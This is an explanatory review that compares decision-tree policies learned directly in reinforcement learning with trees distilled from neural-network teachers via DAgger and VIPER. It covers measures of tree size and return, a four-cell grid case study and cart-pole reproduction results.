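# Decision-tree policies learned directly or distilled from neural networks: size and return compared

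## Tree policies and how their size and return are measured

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns an action to every situation. Most researchers now store the policy in a neural network, but even a small network has thousands of weights that people can't interpret by looking at them. A policy can also be stored in a decision tree, which consists of yes-or-no tests on the situation, with an action at the end of every branch. Anybody can trace by hand what a small tree will do. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, chose trees mainly because existing software tools can prove safety and stability properties for them that are very hard to prove for a network.

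A tree policy can be learned directly or distilled from another policy. In direct learning, an algorithm chooses the tree's tests and actions to maximize reward, with no neural policy to copy. In distillation, researchers first train another kind of policy, usually a neural network, called the teacher, and then fit a tree to its actions. Comparing the two methods requires measures of tree size and performance, and published experiments use several of each.

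### Decision processes, return and value

The usual mathematical model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, also include the probability of starting in each state. A policy is a function from states to actions.

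An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward in it. Many researchers discount later rewards. They multiply a reward t steps into the episode by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Chance affects most episodes, so learning algorithms aim to maximize the expected return, the average over many episodes.

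The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from s onwards under a given policy. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and follows the policy from the next step on. The difference V(s) − Q(s,a) is therefore the expected return the agent loses by taking a once and then going back to the policy. If an MDP is small and fully known, value iteration can compute the best possible values by repeatedly updating each state's value from those of the states that can follow it, until the values converge. The best policy follows from these values. The smaller experiments use such exact solutions for comparison, and sometimes as teachers.

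### A tree as a policy

Each test in a tree policy compares a value computed from the state with a threshold. The state starts at the root, the top of the tree, follows one branch at each test, and ends at one leaf, which holds an action.

Cart-pole is a standard test problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right at every step to keep a pole on the cart from falling. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) includes a tree that balances the pole with three tests. The root compares the angular velocity with a threshold to determine whether the pole is turning left or right. Each branch then tests the angle and pushes the cart in the direction the pole leans. The two branches are almost the same, so the direction of turning affects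 the action only in a narrow band of angles.

All three tests in that tree are axis-aligned, meaning each uses a single feature. An oblique test compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold.

### Why trees need special training

A neural network is trained in small steps: the algorithm calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the output, then moves the weights in the direction that raises the return. This method does not work on an ordinary tree. Suppose a test has the threshold 0.10 and a state has the feature value 0.30. Raising the threshold to 0.11, or to 0.29, changes nothing for that state, but at 0.30 the state switches branches. The derivative of the output with respect to the threshold is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump. The choice of feature cannot be adjusted gradually either, because there is nothing halfway between testing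 the angle and testing the velocity. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, gave this as the reason trees were rare in reinforcement learning.

Trying every possible tree is impractical. For example, a four-by-four grid in which the state is a pair of coordinates has six possible tests (three thresholds for each coordinate) and four actions, so a tree with seven tests and eight leaves can take 6^7 × 4^8 forms, about 18 billion. An algorithm also can't judge the parts of a tree separately, because an action in one state changes which states come next. Optimising a tree on a fixed table of states and actions is therefore not enough, as Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPOT*.

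Several kinds of method get round these difficulties. Exact solvers turn the MDP and the tree's structure into an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables and search for the best tree of a given size. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) solves this as a single problem with a program called OMDT, while Xiong and colleagues solve a series of smaller problems. Policy-gradient methods for hard trees keep an ordinary tree throughout training and work around the jumps that obstruct its gradient. The DTPO algorithm of Vos and Verwer does this by refitting the tree to improved action probabilities after each batch of experience. SYMPOL, introduced in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024), instead ignores the rounding step when computing derivatives. Soft-tree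 methods, such as that of Silva and colleagues, blend all branches with adjustable weights during training and then harden the result into an ordinary tree. Evolutionary methods randomly vary a population of trees and keep those with the highest return. The iterative bounding MDPs of Topin and colleagues (2021) add the tree's tests to the agent's actions, so that a standard learning algorithm can build the tree by choosing which tests to run before it acts.

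OMDT and SPOT require the complete table of transition probabilities and rewards, which rules them out for most practical tasks, whereas DTPO, SYMPOL and the soft trees can learn from a simulator. Vos and Verwer list a complete specification of the MDP among the requirements of iterative bounding MDPs, but Kohler and colleagues call that a misunderstanding. OMDT and SYMPOL also fix the depth of the tree before training, so the user has to choose the size limit. A depth that is too small can restrict the policy, and one that is too large can leave a tree that needs pruning.

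### Distillation step by step

Distillation avoids the gradient problem by turning control into classification. Bastani and colleagues support it with an observation from earlier work on compressing networks: networks may do better than simpler models because they are easier to train, not because simpler models cannot represent the solution. If so, a tree can represent a good policy that would have been hard to find by training the tree directly.

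CART, the standard greedy algorithm for growing trees, which Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, fits the tree to a table whose rows each hold a state and the teacher's action there. It tries every feature and threshold and keeps the test that splits the rows into the two least mixed groups, then repeats the search inside each group. It stops splitting a group when the group contains only one action or the tree reaches its size limit. Each leaf receives the most common action among its rows.

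CART never goes back to revise a test, which makes it fast but sometimes leads to a poor tree. Suppose the correct action is "left" when exactly one of two features is high, and "right" otherwise. Splitting on either feature alone leaves both groups half "left" and half "right", so CART finds no gain in that split, even though a perfect three-test tree begins with it. Vos and Verwer include a problem like this in their tests, and cite a 1996 result by Michael Kearns that greedy trees can be arbitrarily poor.

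The simplest form of distillation records the teacher's actions in the states it visits and uses CART to fit a tree to these records. Textbooks such as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) call this behavioural cloning. Because the records cover only states the teacher visits, a tree that makes one mistake may land in a state for which it has no examples, where it makes more mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a copy that errs with probability ε on the teacher's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes in T steps. For an error rate of 1% and an episode of 100 steps, that is 100 mistakes, or one at every step.

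Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In its plainest form it works as follows.

1. Run the teacher and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Fit the student, here a tree, to the records.
3. Run the student, and look up what the teacher would have done in every state the student visited.
4. Add these new records to the old ones, refit the student to all of them, and return to step 3.

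After a set number of rounds, the algorithm outputs the student that performed best on fresh data. The teacher's labels now cover the states that the student's mistakes lead to. If the student errs with probability ε on the states it visits, its return falls short of the teacher's by at most uTε, where u is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over afterwards. In the example above, with u = 1, the bound falls from 100 to 1. But when one mistake forfeits all later reward, as when the pole falls, u grows with T and most of the advantage disappears.

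This theory fits small trees badly. It assumes a convex loss, which trees do not have, so Bastani and colleagues call their use of the loop a heuristic. It also compares the student with the best available student, so if no tree of the permitted size can imitate the teacher closely, ε stays large however many rounds the loop runs.

VIPER, the algorithm that Bastani and colleagues built on DAgger, changes the data that CART receives. DAgger treats all mistakes alike. VIPER instead draws a new sample from the records before each fit, and picks each record with a probability proportional to the weight

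w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s,a),

where V and Q belong to the teacher. The weight is the price of the worst action available in s. Where every action leads to much the same return, w(s) is close to zero and the record seldom enters the sample.

A made-up example with two states and two actions shows the effect of VIPER's weights. In state A, the teacher's Q-values are 10 for left and 9.5 for right, so the teacher goes left and the weight is 10 − 9.5 = 0.5. In state B, they are 2 for left and 10 for right, so the teacher goes right and the weight is 10 − 2 = 8. The records contain A 80 times and B 20 times, and the tree is so small that both states end in the same leaf. Without weights, the leaf is assigned left, by 80 records to 20. The tree then agrees with the teacher in 80% of the records, but it loses 8 points of Q-value on each of the 20 visits to B, for a total of 160. With VIPER's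 weights, A counts for 80 × 0.5 = 40 and B for 20 × 8 = 160, so the leaf is assigned right. Agreement drops to 20%, but the total loss also drops, to 80 × 0.5 = 40.

A policy that copies its teacher more faithfully can earn a lower return, and the gap has no upper limit. Bastani and colleagues construct an MDP in which a policy that always goes left matches the teacher in all but one step of the horizon but earns nothing. A policy that always goes right differs from the teacher almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum return.

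When there are more than two actions, the weight can overstate the danger of a mistake. A state with one disastrous action gets a high weight even if the tree is likely to confuse only two harmless ones. This problem doesn't arise with two actions, because the wrong action is always the worst one. Some teachers, such as networks trained by policy gradients, output action probabilities but no Q-values. For these, VIPER uses the log probability in place of Q, so a state counts as critical if the teacher almost never takes some action there. This measures the teacher's confidence, which may or may not track the reward at stake.

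The weights do not remove the basic objection to distillation, that it optimises return only indirectly, through resemblance to a teacher. Bastani and colleagues prove that the losses the teacher assigns to a student's actions, summed over the states the student actually visits, exactly equal the gap in return between the two. But the training records also come from the teacher's first run and from earlier students, so a tree with eight leaves may use some of them on states that the finished tree never reaches. Xiong and colleagues call the result an imitation gap, since the best small tree may behave quite differently from the best unrestricted policy. Direct learning has no such gap in principle, but it must find its tree without a teacher's help, and experiments are needed to show how often it succeeds.

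### Measuring size

Depth is the number of tests on the longest path from the root to a leaf. A full tree of depth d has 2^d leaves and 2^d − 1 tests, or 2^(d+1) − 1 nodes if both count as nodes.

| Depth | Most leaves | Most tests | Most nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 63 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 2,047 |

A tree with k leaves has k − 1 tests and 2k − 1 nodes, even if it is not full. The 769-node tree that VIPER extracted for the video game Pong therefore has 385 leaves and must be at least nine tests deep.

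Researchers count nodes differently, so a reader who overlooks the definition can misjudge a tree's size by a factor of two. Bastani and colleagues include leaves in their node counts. Their smallest cart-pole tree has "3 nodes", one test and two leaves. Vos and Verwer describe a full tree of depth 3 by its seven decision nodes, while others would call it a 15-node tree. In their later work on DTPO, a tree trained with a limit of 32 leaves ends up with "29 nodes", which means 15 leaves if the count includes tests and 29 if it does not.

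Limiting leaves is also different from limiting depth. A tree with at most 16 leaves can have 15 tests along a single path, which lets it divide a small region of the state space finely. A tree limited to depth 4 can also have 16 leaves, but only if it is balanced. Pruning affects the reported size too. Vos and Verwer merge neighbouring leaves that hold the same action, in both DTPO's and VIPER's trees, and Marton and colleagues remove paths whose outcome an earlier test has already determined. Both operations reduce the reported size without changing the policy, so comparing a pruned tree with an unpruned one puts the unpruned tree at an unfair disadvantage.

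Size also limits the number of different actions a policy can take, since a tree with k leaves can output at most k. In one of Vos and Verwer's problems, a shop has 100 possible actions when deciding how many items to order, but a tree of depth 3 can use at most eight of them.

These counts do not measure how complicated each test or leaf is. If the right action depends on whether x is greater than y, one oblique test is enough, whereas axis-aligned tests can only approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase, and a closer approximation needs more steps. The oblique tree is smaller by every measure in the table, but it is not necessarily easier to read, since each test may combine all the features, with a weight for each. Similarly, a tree with a formula in each leaf instead of a fixed action may be smaller without being easier to read.

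### Measuring return

Some experiments report discounted returns and others report plain totals, which can change how serious a failure looks. Suppose a policy earns one point per step and an episode can last 500 steps. A tree that fails at step 250 collects 250 points, half the maximum. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the same tree scores about 91.9 out of a possible 99.3, or 93%. Vos and Verwer maximise the discounted return in their work on OMDT but report undiscounted returns in their work on DTPO, so the same problem can appear in both with returns that are not directly comparable.

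Raw returns are also hard to compare across problems, since one task may pay up to 500 points and another may only ever hand out penalties. Many authors therefore rescale them. For OMDT, Vos and Verwer define the normalised return so that a policy which acts at random scores 0 and the best unrestricted policy scores 1:

normalised return = (R − R_random) / (R_best − R_random).

A score below 0 need not indicate an error. An agent following a tree whose only leaf is "go east" never reaches a goal to the north-east, while an agent that wanders at random sometimes does.

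After rescaling, a five-point difference in return between two trees can look small or large, depending on the gap between the returns of the two reference policies. Returns of 495 and 490 become 0.99 and 0.98 on a problem where random play earns 0 and the best policy earns 500, but returns of 99 and 94 become 0.90 and 0.40 where random play earns 90 and the best policy earns 100. Whether five points matter depends on the task, and readers cannot judge that from the normalised returns. Averaging normalised returns over many problems also gives the most weight to problems where the reference policies' returns are close together.

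Normalized scores also depend on the upper reference. Some papers set 1 at the teacher's return instead of the optimum. If random play earns 0, the teacher 80 and the best policy 100, a distilled tree that earns 78 scores 0.975 relative to the teacher and 0.78 relative to the best policy. A tree that outperforms a weak teacher scores above 1 on the teacher's scale.

Training involves chance, so researchers repeat it with different random seeds and may report the mean or the best result. Vos and Verwer do both with DTPO. Their main comparison averages three seeds, and their study of tree size highlights the best of six. The best result is a fair figure for someone who can train six trees and keep one, but it favors methods whose results vary widely, because they are more likely to produce an unusually good run.

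### Two forms of the question

One can compare direct learning with distillation by fixing the tree size and seeing which gives more return, or by fixing the return and seeing which gives the smaller tree.

Which method compares better can depend on the tree size or target return chosen. For example, direct learning might reach a normalised return of 0.90 with 8 leaves and 0.94 with 64, while distillation reaches 0.70 with 8 leaves and 0.99 with 64. Direct learning then has the higher return at 8 leaves and needs the smaller tree for a target of 0.90, but only distillation reaches a target of 0.97 within 64 leaves. Where return rises slowly with size, raising the target by 0.01 can require several times as many leaves, so the size of tree needed to "match" a network can depend heavily on how large a gap in return still counts as a match.

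Comparing the returns of trees under a fixed size limit is the easier experiment. Vos and Verwer do this in both of their studies, limiting OMDT to depth 3 and DTPO to 16 leaves. It suits a reader who has decided how large a tree a person can still follow. Comparing the sizes of trees that reach a fixed return suits an engineer who must replace a network without losing performance. Bastani and colleagues did this on Pong, where they looked for the smallest tree that reached each score and found VIPER's trees roughly ten times smaller than DAgger's. Both are distillation methods, so the experiment doesn't cover direct learning. Making both comparisons at once requires training trees of many sizes by both routes and plotting return against size, as Vos and Verwer did for a few problems with trees of up to 128 leaves.

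## A four-cell grid world where the best tree is known

To tell whether a method has missed a good small tree, researchers need a problem whose best small tree they already know. Kohler and colleagues built such a problem for their 2026 study in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*. It has four states, and a tree with a single test solves it perfectly. Distillation sometimes missed that tree, and the direct method in the study, iterative bounding, missed it most of the time.

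### The grid and its one-test tree

The grid is two cells wide and two cells high, and the goal is the bottom-right cell. The state is the coordinates of the agent's cell, x and y, each either 0.5 or 1.5. The agent starts in any of the four cells with equal probability and can move up, down, left or right. Every action in the goal cell gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent there, and all other actions give a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.99.

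The best tree tests whether x ≤ 1. If so, the agent is in the left column and goes right. Otherwise it goes down. The agent reaches the goal from the top left by moving right and then down, and from each of the other two non-goal cells in one move. The discounted return averages 99.0 over the four starting cells, which no policy can beat. A second tree does equally well by testing y ≤ 1, then going right in the bottom row and down in the top row.

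### Why a perfect teacher can produce a bad tree

Eight deterministic policies earn the maximum return on this grid. The agent has to go right from the bottom left and down from the top right, but it can do either from the top left, and all four actions give the same reward in the goal cell. A neural network or a table of Q-values could store any of the eight policies, but only two fit in a one-test tree. Such a tree has two leaves, so it can't represent the four policies that move left or up in the goal cell, because they use three different actions. The other two policies that don't fit use only right and down, but they take one of those actions in a single corner, and isolating a corner requires two tests.

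Suppose the teacher moves left in the goal cell and right from the top-left cell. CART chooses the test x ≤ 1 and correctly assigns "right" to the left column. The other leaf covers both the goal cell, where the teacher goes left, and the top-right cell, where it goes down. If more records come from the goal cell, the leaf becomes "left". An agent that starts in the top row then moves back and forth between the two top cells forever. The tree matches the teacher in three of the four cells, but its average return is 49.75, about half the maximum.

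Kohler and colleagues trained their teachers by Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q-values and, after each step, moves one entry towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. When several actions have the same Q-value, the program can take the first on its list, as a standard textbook does, or pick one at random. Over 100 runs of 10,000 steps, both rules consistently produced optimal teachers. DAgger and VIPER returned an optimal one-test tree more often when the teacher broke ties at random, and VIPER did so almost every time. Taking the first action most often produced a teacher that moved left in the goal cell.

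VIPER's weights should prevent this failure when the teacher's Q-values are exact. All actions in the goal cell are worth the same, so the cell would have a weight of zero and VIPER would never sample it, leaving three cells that always fit a one-test tree. But this teacher's Q-values were estimates. Q-learning updates the action with the highest estimate most often, so the estimates for the other actions probably lagged behind, which would give the goal cell a positive weight. If that is the cause, a more accurate teacher would help VIPER but not DAgger, which ignores the weights.

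Exact ties are common in grid worlds and rarer in tasks with continuous states, so we can't infer from this experiment how often they harm distillation in other environments. Vos and Verwer did find that distilled trees wasted capacity on FrozenLake, a larger grid world.

One remedy is to give the tree-building algorithm every optimal action for each state instead of just one. On the four-cell grid, such a table would list all four actions for the goal cell and two for the top left, and the test x ≤ 1 would satisfy it. In *dtControl 2+ε*, Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) compute such tables from a complete model of the task and build trees from them. Their tool also drops choices that hardly matter. In their example, a robot crosses a hillside grid and slides south on 10% of its moves. The tool's predecessor needed 33 nodes to represent an optimal policy exactly, while the new tool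 needed 21 after discarding, among other things, choices for cells the robot never reaches. When the user allowed a loss of 0.001 in the probability of success, five nodes were enough.

### Building a tree by acting

Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) introduced iterative bounding in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*. The agent keeps a lower and an upper bound on each feature, starting with the feature's full range. An information-gathering action compares one feature with a threshold and tightens a bound according to the result, without moving the agent. An ordinary action moves the agent and resets the bounds. Each information-gathering action also earns a fixed reward, ζ (zeta), whose size affects how attractive these actions are.

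The policy takes only the bounds as input. If it also received the coordinates, it could pick the right move immediately, without testing anything. Given only the bounds, a deterministic policy must take the same action whenever the bounds are the same, as a tree does at each node. To extract the tree, a program looks up the policy's action at the widest bounds, which gives the root, and then follows both outcomes of every test until the policy outputs a move.

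Here is how the one-test tree guides an agent that starts in the top-left cell:

| Step | Agent's cell | Bounds on x | Bounds on y | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | top left | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | test x ≤ 1 | ζ |
| 1 | top left | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | go right | 0 |
| 2 | top right | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | test x ≤ 1 | ζ |
| 3 | top right | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | go down | 0 |
| 4 | goal | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | test x ≤ 1 | ζ |
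| 5 | goal | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | go down | 1 |

The agent then repeats steps 4 and 5 forever.

### Why the task is partially observable

At steps 0, 2 and 4 the agent is in three different cells, but the policy receives the same bounds. A problem in which the agent must act without observing the full state is a partially observable MDP. Agents usually handle this by remembering earlier observations. For example, an agent that had just gone right from the left column could skip the test, because it must now be in the right column. But a tree starts again from the root at every move, so its policy has to be memoryless, meaning it depends only on the current observation. The policy also has to be deterministic.

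Both restrictions can reduce the return. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the best memoryless policy may have to randomise, and even then it may be worse than one that uses history. In the four-cell grid, for example, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between right and down, without testing anything, soon reaches the goal from any cell. Kohler and colleagues derive formulas for the returns of several policies when tests count as steps. The table gives the results for ζ = 0.5, next to the same policies' returns on the original grid, where tests take no time. All returns are discounted.

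| Policy | Return on the grid | Return with tests as steps, ζ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between right and down | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| One-test tree | 99.0 | 73.9 |
| Tree with a second test on one side | 99.0 | 73.6 |
| Testing forever | 0 | 50.0 |
| Always the same move, right or down | 49.75 | 49.75 |

The one-test tree is best on the grid, but in the version used for training it tests on every second step, so it collects the goal reward only half as often. It is still the best deterministic memoryless policy there for almost every ζ between 0 and 1, though the coin toss gets a higher return over nearly all of that range.

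This handicap comes partly from the design of the 2026 study, which discounts tests and moves alike. Topin and colleagues used a separate discount factor close to 1 for tests and made ζ a small penalty. If tests were not discounted and each carried a penalty of 0.001, the one-test tree would earn 98.9 and beat the coin toss, but the policy would still be unable to observe its cell.

Finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Even this four-cell grid has about 10 million such policies, because there are nine possible sets of bounds and six actions (four moves and two tests). Learning algorithms avoid trying them all, but hidden states make their estimates unstable. The value of acting at the widest bounds depends on which cell the agent is likely to be in, which depends on the rest of the policy. Changing the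 action at one set of bounds therefore changes the values at the others.

### How often learning found the tree

Kohler and colleagues chose 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1 and trained each algorithm 100 times on each value, with different random seeds. They tested Q-learning, Sarsa (a close relative of Q-learning that updates using the action the agent actually takes next) and a policy-gradient method. They also tested an asymmetric version of each, which can use the hidden coordinates during training but not afterwards. Asymmetric Q-learning, for example, keeps one table of Q-values for the bounds alone, which determines the policy, and another for the bounds and coordinates together. Both tables learn from the second table's estimates of future reward. Topin and colleagues had used the same idea with neural networks.

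None of the six algorithms found the one-test tree often. The most common result was a tree with no tests, which repeats one move forever. At ζ = 0.5, Q-learning returned such a tree in almost all of its 100 runs. The asymmetric versions of Q-learning and Sarsa found the best tree more often than the standard versions.

All these runs used the same exploration rate and learning rate where those applied, so the researchers next fixed ζ at 0.5 and varied the settings. They tried 192 combinations for Q-learning and 768 for its asymmetric version, running each ten times for a million steps. Standard Q-learning found the one-test tree about 3% of the time. When the policy could see the coordinates, Q-learning found the best policy about 50% of the time, both on the plain grid and with the testing actions added. The extra actions alone therefore do not explain the 3% success rate.

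These percentages include runs with poor settings, which is why Q-learning solved even the plain four-cell grid only half the time. With their best settings, asymmetric Q-learning and asymmetric Sarsa both found the one-test tree in all ten runs, while the policy-gradient method found it in four. A user who keeps the best of many trees also needs only one success, and at a success rate of 3%, 100 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Those runs would take 100 million steps on a grid with four cells, and larger problems are unlikely to take fewer.

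### What makes learning fail

To check that partial observability was the cause, Kohler and colleagues turned the four cells into a classification task. Each cell has one of two labels, the agent earns 1 for naming the label correctly, and the next cell is drawn at random whatever the agent does. The policy still sees only bounds, but the chance that a hidden cell has a given label is now the share of cells within the bounds that have it, regardless of the agent's earlier choices. The task is therefore equivalent to an ordinary MDP whose states are the bounds. Over 200 values of ζ, all three standard algorithms consistently found the best tree.

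This supports their explanation, although the classification task also removes the need to plan, since no action affects what comes next. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) provides similar evidence from a quite different problem, a control task in which the agent observes one of two coordinates. The best memoryless policy has a control cost only 10.4% higher than the ideal controller's, but a standard learning algorithm settles on a policy whose cost is 35% higher than that of the best memoryless one. The hidden coordinate biases the algorithm's value estimates, so it moves away from the good policy. The bias disappears when the value estimates can use both coordinates, which is consistent with the gain from asymmetric learning on the grid.

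An earlier study by Kohler, Akrour and Preux, *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023), found an obstacle besides partial observability. The researchers applied asymmetric neural methods to seven classification tasks, each with 16 data points that a depth-2 tree can separate perfectly. None of the methods consistently found the best tree in five runs per task. By replacing parts of the algorithm with exact calculations, the researchers traced the failure mainly to the neural networks' approximations. Such tasks can be rewritten as fully observable, so a larger problem that needs neural networks may be hard to solve even without hidden states.

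The original 2021 results of Topin and colleagues favor iterative bounding. In one task, an agent has to make an item from its prerequisites, and seven yes-or-no features describe the state. Over 50 trials, the best version of iterative bounding always reached the maximum return, with trees of average depth 3.9. VIPER, copying an exact solution, reached the same return with trees of depth 6. In another task, the agent drives along a three-lane road where the first lane gives slightly less reward and the other two have potholes. The teacher weaves between lanes, and when VIPER copies it with a tree too shallow to track the potholes, the agent drives into them. Iterative bounding at the same depth learned to stay in the first lane. Topin and colleagues designed the road task to show this advantage, and when Kohler and colleagues repeated the cart-pole experiment from the 2021 work, imitation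 did better. Still, the original results show that iterative bounding can find useful trees on problems larger than four cells.

Kohler and colleagues nevertheless advise against trying further to overcome the partial observability. They recommend imitation learning, which they say works well in practice, or direct learning of trees whose structure is fixed in advance. They add that iterative bounding also leaves users to guess which tests to offer and what ζ to set. The grid strongly supports fixing the structure. At depth one, there are two possible tests and four possible actions for each of the two leaves, so a computer can evaluate all 32 trees at once. The grid gives weaker support for imitation, whose success there depended on how the teacher broke ties. The failures of iterative bounding do not count against OMDT, DTPO, SYMPOL or soft trees, because those methods evaluate their tests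 directly on the state instead of learning from bounds alone.

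## Cart-pole with trees of two levels

Researchers try out new tree policies on cart-pole more often than on any other problem. Topin and colleagues compared iterative bounding with VIPER on it in 2021, limiting both to trees of depth 2, and found almost no difference. When Kohler and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026, distillation did clearly better. The trees from the 2026 experiment are small enough to read in full, so we can work out why some balance the pole for longer.

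### The task and its two caps

The pole is hinged to the top of the cart, which runs along a frictionless track. The agent must push the cart left or right with a fixed force at every step. The four features (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) each start at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05, so the cart begins near the middle with the pole almost upright.

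The agent earns 1 point per step. The episode ends when the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the middle, when the pole leans more than 12 degrees (Topin and colleagues give 15), or when it reaches the step limit, which is 200 in version 0 of the task and 500 in version 1. A step lasts 0.02 seconds in the standard software, so these limits are 4 and 10 seconds. All cart-pole returns in this section are undiscounted, so each equals the number of steps the episode lasted.

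The cap on episode length hides differences between good policies. On version 0, a tree that would drop the pole at step 201 scores 200, the same as one that would balance it for an hour. Bad policies are still easy to spot, because an agent that always pushes the same way lasts only about ten steps.

### VIPER's one-test tree

Bastani and colleagues tried VIPER on a variant of cart-pole in 2018. The agent had to keep the pole up while moving the cart to the right, for at most 200 steps. The teacher was a neural network with one hidden layer, trained by policy gradients, and it scored 200 in each of 100 episodes. VIPER extracted trees of various sizes, and the smallest, with one test and two leaves, also scored 200.

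The same experiment included an early comparison of VIPER with fitted Q iteration, which has no fully trained teacher. Instead, a neural network estimates Q-values while the algorithm repeatedly refits a tree policy. After 200,000 training episodes, this tree scored 104.3. VIPER reached 200 in far fewer episodes, even counting those used to train its teacher.

A tree this small is also easy to check. Using a linear approximation of the physics, an automatic prover took 1.5 seconds to show that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. But a perfect score doesn't guarantee stability, which in control theory means that the system settles at its target. On ordinary cart-pole, without the movement to the right, both the network and its tree scored a perfect 200, but neither was stable. Bastani and colleagues got a stable tree, still with only one test, by switching to a teacher from classical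 control theory and replacing the fixed push in each leaf with a linear formula.

### The 2021 comparison: almost a tie

Topin and colleagues used version 0 of cart-pole, limited all trees to depth 2 and ran 50 trials of each method. VIPER's first teacher was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q-values, trained for 100,000 steps. Its second was a policy computed by backward induction, which finds the best actions by working back from the end of the episode. VIPER's trees scored 200 in all 50 trials with each teacher.

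Direct learning used three algorithms adapted to iterative bounding, in which the agent learns when to run a test and when to push the cart. The algorithms were DQN again, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and model-free episodic control (MFEC). PPO is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy, and MFEC estimates Q-values from the most similar situations in its memory. The trees averaged returns of 198.72 with DQN, 199.32 with PPO and 200 with MFEC.

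The largest gap between the two methods was therefore 1.3 points out of 200. Nearly every tree reached the cap, so the experiment could not have shown which method made better trees. It did suggest that both methods could reliably produce a good tree, but the 2026 results contradict this for direct learning.

### The 2026 reproduction

Kohler and colleagues reran the DQN and PPO versions on the same task. The 2021 paper left out some details they needed, so they tried several possibilities for each.

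The most important gap was that Topin and colleagues did not explain how they had kept the cart-pole trees to two levels. Kohler and colleagues tried three options: ending the episode when the agent ran too many tests in a row, subtracting a point for each extra test, and setting no limit. They combined each option with two or three thresholds per feature and a reward of −0.01 or 0.01 per test, which made 12 variants of the task. The original used three thresholds and a reward of −0.01.

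They also had to guess which DQN program to use and which activation function, the formula each unit of the network applies to its input. They tried two activation functions with both algorithms, and two levels of initial exploration with DQN. That gave 48 combinations for DQN and 24 for PPO. They trained each combination with 20 random seeds and tested every resulting tree on 100 episodes.

The teachers for the distilled trees were ordinary DQN and PPO networks trained on cart-pole, again with 20 seeds. VIPER and DAgger were used to copy the DQN teachers, and DAgger alone to copy the PPO teachers. Both methods fitted depth-2 trees to 10,000 of the teacher's moves.

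| Method | Mean return, Topin and colleagues | Return, Kohler and colleagues | Best single tree, Kohler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative bounding with DQN | 198.72 | 53 (best mean) | about 160 |
| Iterative bounding with PPO | 199.32 | 139 (best mean) | about 175 |
| Iterative bounding with MFEC | 200 | not rerun | not rerun |
| Distillation | 200 | 185 (typical tree) | 200 (VIPER, DQN teacher) |

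The means of 53 and 139 overstate how well direct learning performs, because they come from the best of the 48 and 24 combinations, respectively. Both of the best combinations rewarded the agent with 0.01 for each test instead of penalizing it. With the original thresholds and penalty, the best means were 24 for DQN and 119 for PPO.

Even the best of the 20 trees learned directly with PPO scored about 175, less than a typical distilled tree.

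Most distilled trees scored near the top and were almost identical from seed to seed, usually testing angular velocity at the root with only slightly different thresholds. The scores of the directly learned trees clustered at both ends of the scale. The most common of these trees either pushed the same way or repeated the same test forever, and scored 12 with PPO and 9.5 with DQN.

Kohler and colleagues say that the directly learned trees scored at the two extremes about equally often, but judging from the averages, PPO seems to have succeeded more often than it failed. The PPO trees had a mean score of 139 and a best score of 175, so at most four of the 20 can have scored as low as 12. By the same calculation, up to 14 DQN trees could have scored that low.

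### How far the reproduction settles the matter

The DQN result is weak evidence against the original because the two teams trained for different lengths of time. Topin and colleagues trained for a million episodes, and Kohler and colleagues for a million steps. An episode lasts about ten pushes for a very poor agent and 200 for a perfect one, so the original agent got roughly ten to 200 times as much training. The original team also wrote its own version of an improved DQN, while the 2026 team used a standard DQN from a public library. With these settings, DQN had trouble learning even ordinary cart-pole, where the agent has no tests to choose.

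The PPO result is harder to explain. The 2026 team used the same network sizes and trained for 4 million steps, compared with at most 3.2 million in the original, but got a mean return of 139 instead of 199. Ordinary PPO reached 200 on cart-pole within a few thousand steps, so the task was not too hard for the algorithm. As on the four-cell grid, the difficulty came from having to learn the tree's tests as well.

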